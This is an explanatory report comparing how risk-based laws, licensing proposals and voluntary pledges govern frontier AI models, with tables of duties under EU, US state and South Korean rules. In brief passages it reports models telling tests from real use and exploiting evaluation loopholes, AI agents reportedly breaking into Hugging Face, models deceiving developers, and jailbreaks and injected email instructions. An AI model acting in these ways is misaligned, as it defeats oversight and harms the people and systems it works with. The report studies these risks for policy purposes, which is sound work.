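# Risk-Based Rules, Licensing of Development or Voluntary Commitments: The Evidence on Making AI Safe for Global Use

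## The three approaches and what would count as evidence

AI regulation is the laws, permits and public promises that govern how organizations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023 much of it has concerned general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and answer questions in almost any field. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. By early 2026 at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations.

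The harms range from fraud and unfair hiring decisions to cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. To reduce them, a government can set a company's duties according to risk, require it to get a license before developing a system, or rely on its voluntary commitments. The outcome that matters is deployment safety, meaning how little harm an AI system causes, or is likely to cause, once people can use it.

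### Duties, permissions and promises

Risk-tiered rules impose binding duties that increase with the estimated danger of an AI use or model. A company doesn't need general permission to go ahead, but it faces penalties if it neglects them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, is the standard example. It prohibits a short list of uses, puts heavy duties on others, such as screening job applicants, and leaves most software alone. A separate tier covers general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced ones must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

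Licensing is a legal requirement to get an authority's permission before training, releasing or selling a model. The authority may refuse, or withdraw its permission later. Most countries regulate medicines this way. One proposal for AI is the MONITOR Act, a bill that US Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, under which an advanced model would need approval before release. A license requirement keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, whereas a duty lets the company release the model and answer for it afterwards. Licensing is the strongest form of regulated development, a wider group of rules that apply to the making of a model itself.

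A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed that by December 31 each will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

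### What triggers a rule, and how strong it is

Debates about AI regulation often confuse what triggers a rule (a use of AI, a model or a developer) with how much the rule demands (a voluntary promise, a legal duty or prior permission). The trigger does not determine how strict the rule is, though people who argue for "regulating uses, not models" usually believe they are arguing for lighter regulation.

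Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make this point with HB 1709, a bill that the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. It applied to uses of AI and would have placed a very heavy burden on companies. They would have had to write an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan or medical care. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a firm posting a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, since an algorithm decides who sees the post. The bill would also have missed dangers that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive, which a model's users cannot see or fix.

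Model triggers have a different weakness. They usually rely on a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A legislature could try to name the dangerous abilities instead, but then a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

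They prefer rules that cover the developer, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regulators can examine a drug itself because a pill, once shipped, does not usually become riskier through anything its manufacturer does next, but they watch the bank because its products can turn dangerous overnight when its internal processes fail. The paper treats frontier AI as more like banking, because a company keeps updating, monitoring and defending its systems after release. (The paper predates Ball's move to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) This approach would clearly miss a cheap but dangerous model from a company below the spending line. The paper's answer is that the most widely deployed systems will come from the largest developers for the foreseeable future. That is plausible, but it does not cover a small firm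 that releases an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify.

They deliberately leave open how strict the rule should be, and a developer trigger could lead to a rule of any strictness. The table sorts the main examples by both questions.

| Regime | Trigger | Strength | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 1709 | Use | Duty | Abandoned in 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Model | Duty | Vetoed in 2024 |
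| EU AI Act, general-purpose tier | Model | Duty | In force |
| California SB 53 | Model, with more duties for large developers | Duty | Signed in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Developer | Duty | Since revised |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Model | Promise (companies may take part) | Signed |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Developer | Promise | Signed by six companies |
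| MONITOR Act | Model | Permission | Bill before Congress |

A regime's label does not reliably show where it belongs in this table. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a "risk-based system", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Yet its requirements vary with the size of the developer, and coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development, according to a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte. So a "risk-based" law can regulate development, and its tiers need not measure the risk of any particular model. The revised version that Representative Lori Trahan put forward is stronger, because it would give the government power to block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues report.

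The EU uses a voluntary code to support binding duties. Companies can choose whether to sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, but their duties under the AI Act apply either way. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets those duties, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this another way.

In the United States, by contrast, practice has been stricter than the label. The executive order of June 2, 2026 imposed no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that agencies would set a classified benchmark for a model's hacking ability, and developers of models above that threshold could choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access. By the end of that month, before officials had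 finished the framework, OpenAI was offering its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that it did so at the administration's request. A request that a company feels unable to refuse is hard to place on the scale, but it is closer to a permission requirement than the text of the order suggests. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

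Supporters of one approach often want another as well. Three state legislators who wrote binding frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have also asked companies for a voluntary, independently verified agreement to slow development until safety research catches up (Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

### From calls for licensing to government review

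OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as a sign of how prominent safety then was. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to suffice. It also considered a supervisor with power to punish violations, and licenses for deploying, and possibly for developing, frontier models. But the safety commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House that July were voluntary.

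Voluntary commitments and legislation both advanced in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May, leading AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, documents stating which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. CSIS counts 20 signatories. The EU enacted the AI Act the following month, after revising it to address generative models. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and let the state seek damages from developers that failed to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm.

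The laws that followed in 2025 were milder. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. Both mainly require developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophe. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. At the federal level, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, and in December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court. His administration wanted a single, lighter federal law to preempt, or override, state laws.

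That position became harder to hold in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring developers to prove models safe before release, then settled for the voluntary order of June 2. Ten days later it issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from Mythos and its sister model Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that by mid-July officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models. In the same story, a White House official denied that the government gives approvals.

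By then Illinois had joined California and New York in passing an AI law. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The voluntary accord with the six companies came at the end of that month. Federal policy may already have gone further than the accord. If AiSeek's automated digest *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) is correct, incident reporting became mandatory for AI companies in October, with no stated penalties.

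### Four places to look for an effect

Suppose a government adopts some mixture of these measures to get AI developers to keep their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Researchers could look for an effect in what companies publish, what they do, how their models behave in tests, or how much harm occurs.

Published documents are the easiest to examine. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A reader can check whether a framework covers biological weapons and what the developer says it will do. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, if a model reaches the "critical" level, further development stops until safeguards meet a set standard. Laws like SB 53 require companies to publish such documents, so fuller documents after such a law would show that companies complied, but would be only weak evidence that anyone was safer.

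Company practice is more direct evidence, meaning whether the developer ran the tests and whether the results affected any decisions. There is some evidence that this happens. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Outsiders can seldom check such accounts because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, public information is scarce and no standardized external audits exist. Some of what is known came from leaks. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on internal emails, that staff at OpenAI had raised security concerns months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

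Tests of the models themselves don't rely on what the company reports. An independent evaluator can ask a released model for help with a pathogen, rephrase the request a thousand ways and count how often the safeguards fail. This is probably the most informative level for comparing developers, but it has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. The result also depends on the set-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the same model performs better when it has more computing time to answer, and that the software around it changes what it can do.

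The policy is meant to prevent harm in the world, but the data on harm are the worst of all. Cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, yet systematic figures on how common or severe they are remain limited. Catastrophes are even harder to study statistically because there are so few. If three years passed under a new law without one, the yearly risk could still be as high as 63%, since a risk of that size would produce three quiet years about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, ten quiet years would rule out only risks above roughly 26% a year. Nobody would call either level of risk safe, so the absence of disasters cannot show that a law works within any period that matters to policymakers.

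### Why cause is hard to establish

Even a clear improvement in safety would be hard to credit to a particular rule, partly because there are very few developers to compare. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier companies at five to ten. Suppose there were six, and a government picked three at random to follow a new rule. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if the three regulated companies all turned out safer than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. That only just reaches the usual standard for statistical significance. Real evidence would be weaker, because governments do not choose companies at random, and companies that sign a pledge may be the ones that already meant to keep it.

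Researchers also usually have no unaffected country to use as a comparison, because developers sell the same model almost everywhere. Illinois requires frontier developers to bring in third-party evaluators, while California only asks them to disclose whether they did. Comparing the safety of AI in Chicago and Los Angeles wouldn't show how much that requirement helps, because people in both cities use the same models, and a flaw found in an Illinois audit gets fixed for Californians too. One developer may also be subject to EU rules, the laws of three states and its own pledges at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed its behavior.

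Timing also makes a rule's effect hard to isolate. Rules and capabilities change together, partly because jumps in capability prompt new rules. The US government had tested some frontier models before 2026, but it stepped up its scrutiny that year largely because Mythos was unusually good at hacking. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore associate the stricter review with more dangerous models and might make the review look harmful. Such comparisons can also make a law look more effective than it was. Developers keep improving their safeguards for commercial reasons, so a statute passed during that trend will seem to have caused some of the improvement. Where legislators copied what leading companies were already doing, as CSIS suggests they often did, those companies could comply almost perfectly without the law having changed anything they did. The law could still lead other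 companies to improve their safeguards, or keep a leading company from weakening its own.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that it was "too early to assess in detail" how the EU's rules, South Korea's new AI law and California's SB 53 would affect risk management or actual risk. The legal texts, however, were already available to compare. Bengio and colleagues also listed the extent to which companies keep voluntary commitments among the gaps in the evidence, and cited one study that found earlier commitments had been fulfilled unevenly.

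## What each law or pledge requires of the same model

The easiest way to compare the laws and pledges is to apply them all to one company. The invented developer used here has annual revenue above $500 million and two closed models, which customers can use but cannot download. It trained the smaller model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the larger one with 2 × 10^26, almost seven times as much. It sells both models in the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois, and it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

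Every law and pledge applies to the larger model. The smaller one is subject to the full set of EU duties but to almost none under the American state laws. The table lists the main duties as written, including some that have not yet taken effect.

| Text | Smaller model | Larger model, before or at release | After an incident | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | Same duties as the larger | Test it, assess and reduce risks, secure it; Code signatories also use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
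| California SB 53 | Whistleblower protection only | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None | As in California, plus a filing on ownership | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
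| Illinois SB 315 | None | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As in New York | As in New York | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Tell users that they are dealing with generative AI | The same notice, plus risk assessment and mitigation | Maintain a system for handling incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 22, 2026 |
| Seoul commitments | Depends on its abilities | Publish a safety framework; withhold the model if its risks are too high | Nothing specific | None | May 2024 |

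None of the six makes the developer wait for an official's approval, unlike the MONITOR Act now before Congress.

### Europe's tiers for uses and for models

The EU AI Act's first set of tiers covers uses of AI. Its heavy duties apply to "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring, credit and education. Companies that offer some other systems, including chatbots, mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI.

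The other set of rules covers general-purpose models. As CSIS explains, providers of models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also meet the four duties in the table, from testing to incident reporting. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Both invented models are above the threshold, so the developer has the same duties for each.

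A single product can fall under both sets of duties. If a recruitment firm uses the smaller model to build a tool for screening applicants, the developer has the duties for the model and the firm has the high-risk duties for the tool. Only the developer's duties apply at present, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Omnibus did not change the start date of the general-purpose tier. So for now, the EU's best-known law regulating AI by its uses applies more fully to frontier models than to most high-risk uses.

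The Act describes the four duties only broadly, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must write a safety framework, assess each model against it and decide, using its own criteria, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15.

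The Code also calls for outside evaluators, which the Act does not. According to CSIS, industry objected that this went beyond the law, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Under the final version, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if it has a model similar enough to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified experts. The invented developer could plausibly use the similarity exception for its smaller model if it had an older one of the same kind, but it would have more trouble doing so for the most capable model it has ever built.

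### Three states, one template

The American state laws have a narrower scope. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of their duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

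For the larger model, the developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. By the time the model goes on sale, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, even if the model never goes on sale.

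These laws let companies decide their own safety measures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that legislators received before the final votes, pointed out that the bill set no safety standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. But a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, so part of what used to be a voluntary commitment becomes enforceable.

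This is a real change, though it may also reward companies for promising less. A developer with a vague framework has less to violate than one that commits to stop training at a specified danger level. Developers can also weaken their frameworks later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, main owners and contacts, and neither statute mentions a power to reject it on safety grounds. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

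The Illinois audit is a more substantial addition, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the main way the state went beyond California and New York. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. However, the auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework, so an audit could find full compliance with a framework that was too weak.

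The rules also differ on when a developer must report stolen weights. Suppose thieves copy the weights of the larger model and no one is hurt. Under the Code of Practice, this would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. The three state laws would not require a report, even if the theft might lead to a catastrophe, because they count stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

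The penalties differ even more. If the developer had revenue of $10 billion, the EU could fine it up to $300 million, compared with $1 million or $3 million per violation in the states. A state could allege several violations at once, but it would need a hundred at the highest rate to reach $300 million. The state fines apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but the statutes set no such fine for failing to do so.

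Commentaries on these laws disagree about dates. CSIS says SB 53 applies from January 2027, but the 2027 dates in the statute are deadlines for reports and recommendations from state agencies. The statute sets no separate start date for developers, so their duties began on January 1, 2026, under California's general rule. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives the same date. The National Law Review also distinguishes the duties already in effect from the public summaries due in 2027. The state emergency office, Cal OES, has opened a portal for developers' reports, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

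CSIS also lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the enacted deadline is 72 hours. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028 as the start date for the state's transparency reports, but the act applies that date only to the framework and the audit. Read literally, the act would require a developer releasing a model in 2027 to summarize assessments made under a framework it did not yet require. The state may need to clarify this. As of December 2026, California is the only one of the three states whose duties have begun.

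### South Korea and the Seoul commitments

South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the EU's law, covers both high-impact uses and powerful models, but its implementing decree sets the threshold for models at the American level, 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training. The developer of the larger model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. A foreign company with enough sales or users in the country must also name a local representative.

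If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A fine this small will not deter a large developer by itself. The corrective order matters more, because a company that wants to keep selling in South Korea has a reason to obey it.

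The Seoul commitments have no compute threshold. They apply to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so the smaller model would count if it performed well enough. Developers also promise to hold a model back if they cannot keep its risks below the level they have defined as intolerable, which the state laws do not require. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have made this a legal duty in New York, but CSIS reports that legislators removed it. The strictest rule the invented developer faces on releasing a model in the United States is therefore a voluntary commitment, with no legal penalty for breaking it.

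### Where nine frameworks agree

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call for a safety framework, some public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All but Anthropic's proposal include security measures, and all but the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments protect whistleblowers.

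This agreement is weaker evidence than nine separate judgments would be because, as CSIS points out, many of the same people and companies helped shape these texts. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the EU Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the report that informed SB 53. The frameworks also grew more alike as legislators dropped whatever companies opposed most, including SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The remaining requirements are those that both governments and developers could accept, and they may or may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

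The requirements differ mostly in scope. All the state bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model itself. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A model that systematically misled voters could therefore be a serious matter under the EU Code but fall well outside California's definition of catastrophe.

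Whether to require outside evaluation has been the hardest point to settle. Legislators added this requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York's lawmakers also removed it from the RAISE Act. Illinois kept it, and a Michigan bill at an earlier stage includes it. CSIS worries that obligations on evaluators could discourage independent researchers. In Illinois the risk looks modest because the civil penalties for breaking the audit rules apply to the developer.

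### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute determines whether the state laws apply to a model, so it matters how well compute tracks danger. A compute threshold is simple to write into law, and a developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross it. Compute also worked reasonably well as a measure when the EU drafted its Act. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Since then, developers have gained more from other methods, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

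On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that cast doubt on the American threshold of 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and links to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

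The state laws may still cover Anthropic. The statement is about most of its models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute. Training even one model above the line, or starting to, makes Anthropic a frontier developer. But the company's framework, transparency reports and incident reports only have to cover the models above the line. If Kaplan's figures are right, a developer could release several of the best models in the world in one year and owe California a transparency report on only a few of them.

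All three state laws count later training, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. If the developer put another 8 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning into its smaller model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and all three laws would apply to the model. The EU Act and South Korea's decree also count cumulative training compute, and the Act's preamble names synthetic data generation as well as fine-tuning.

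Compute is harder to count for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Suppose the invented developer distills its larger model into a third one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The state definitions count the new model's own training run and later changes to it, but do not mention the compute used to train the larger model. The third model would reach a twentieth of the American threshold and half of the European one. A draft of the RAISE Act had a category for distilled models, but New York dropped that category. CSIS thinks that naming this one technique would not have solved the problem, because another technique could produce small, powerful models just as well.

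A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from a separate projection that regulators must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would reduce the paperwork but exclude more of the efficient models that Kaplan describes. Changing the threshold therefore cannot both keep ordinary models out and bring efficient ones in.

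*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) already recommended updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on it. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Like the older compute counts, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

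The EU can partly remedy this by designating models. If the distilled model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the AI Office could place it in the top tier without a change to the law. However, officials would first have to learn that the small model was dangerous, and they might learn this only after its release. California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements, but the 10^26 figure is part of the statute.

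A trigger based on the developer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would cover all three of the invented company's models from the start. California already uses a similar trigger for whistleblowers. Once a company qualifies as a frontier developer, its safety staff are protected when they report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including the smaller one. Extending the same scope to frameworks and incident reports would close most of the gap that Kaplan's figures show, but developers would have to do more work on models that are mostly harmless.

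The texts of these laws and pledges do not show whether developers comply, and they give outsiders few ways to find out. The state laws do not require developers to publish how much compute they used, so the public often cannot tell which models the laws cover. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials will release only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

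## What theory and expert judgment predict

Supporters of licensing think that penalties after release come too late for the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues base their argument for this view on three features of the technology.

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also discover more abilities after release. For example, telling a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably.

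Deployed models are also hard to make safe. People keep finding prompts that get around a model's refusals, and an email assistant can follow instructions in an incoming message as if its user had written them. Copies of models also spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them publicly. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT, though later work found that models made this way fell short of ChatGPT.

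A developer may unknowingly release a dangerous model, fail to contain it and be unable to take it back. A license would force the developer to produce evidence before release. Because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally, the paper also considers licenses for training. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, would add a license for the data center. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for its data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it.

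Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing was warranted only where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that applying it to the systems of 2023 could be excessive. Later advocates sometimes leave out this restriction. The requirement for evidence of harm is closer to being met now that developers themselves say they cannot rule out dangerous abilities in some models, but whether other approaches are inadequate is still in dispute.

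### What drug-style approval needs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines could work for frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would collect for itself, so the company tests more. A company that regularly develops new products also has a reason to behave well, because it will soon need the regulator's approval again. That incentive should be strong in AI, where leading developers release several models a year.

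The system depends on conditions that medicines mostly meet. The table applies them to AI, following Carpenter and Ezell's discussion.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | Weak: fine-tuning and added software keep changing the model |
| Known companies | A sponsor files each application | Mostly met for now, but cheaper training could bring in many more |
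| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, counted in large samples | Weakest: nobody can list all the harms or give them reliable probabilities |
| Tests that the regulator can observe | Registered trials in regulated hospitals | Weak: developers share little and keep uneven records |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers rarely pay for unlisted drugs | Partly met: the largest training runs need big data centers, but these could move abroad |
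| A manageable industry with supporting professions | Few firms per disease, and doctors control prescriptions | Partly met: few leading developers, but no equivalent of the prescribing doctor |

Testing looks like the most serious problem. Researchers running a drug trial can count how many of several thousand patients suffer liver damage, but no such sample exists for AI-assisted pandemics. Evaluators can attack a model and see what it does, though they mostly try scenarios somebody has already imagined. Bank stress tests had the same weakness before 2008 because they left out a severe enough fall in house prices. Banks are also far easier to observe, since US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

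Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. US drug approval developed in stages. A 1906 law let the government remove medicines from the market, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962, after pharmacology and clinical statistics had developed. Lighter AI rules could produce the measurements that a later licensing authority would need. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommended incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight because these would inform officials without requiring a drastic increase in their capacity. Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn against rushing into heavy regulation before checking that a proposal is technically and institutionally feasible. But as Carpenter and Ezell admit,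 the worst harms could occur while regulators are still learning.

### Whether a license can be enforced, and who would gain

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) starts from the premise that a license restrains only the developers who apply for one. To catch the others, governments would have to monitor data centers, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, one of the best open-weight language models of mid-2023, took 384 chips and 60 days, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimated would cost under $1 million. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

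Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a regulator could concentrate on five to ten companies, because reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive even as any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore make a company's access to chips conditional on review before training and again before release. Belfield estimates that a 2030 training run could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

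The two sides are mostly talking about different developers. A license could plausibly control the first company to develop a dangerous ability, but not the fiftieth. Belfield says his proposals lose much of their appeal if better algorithms replace computing power, and Kaplan's figures on Claude models suggest this is partly happening. A delay of even a few years could be valuable if defenders used it, for instance to patch software or to make DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

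Kapoor and Narayanan also object that licensing would concentrate power. If thousands of apps run on one company's model, they share its security flaws, and a job applicant whom that model rejects might be turned down by every employer using it. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The best-known advocate of licensing was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts.

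Supporters of licensing largely acknowledge this risk. Smith warns that sprawling requirements could entrench a handful of companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before officials can work for companies they regulated. Those measures would help, but a large company would still find the paperwork easier than a small one would.

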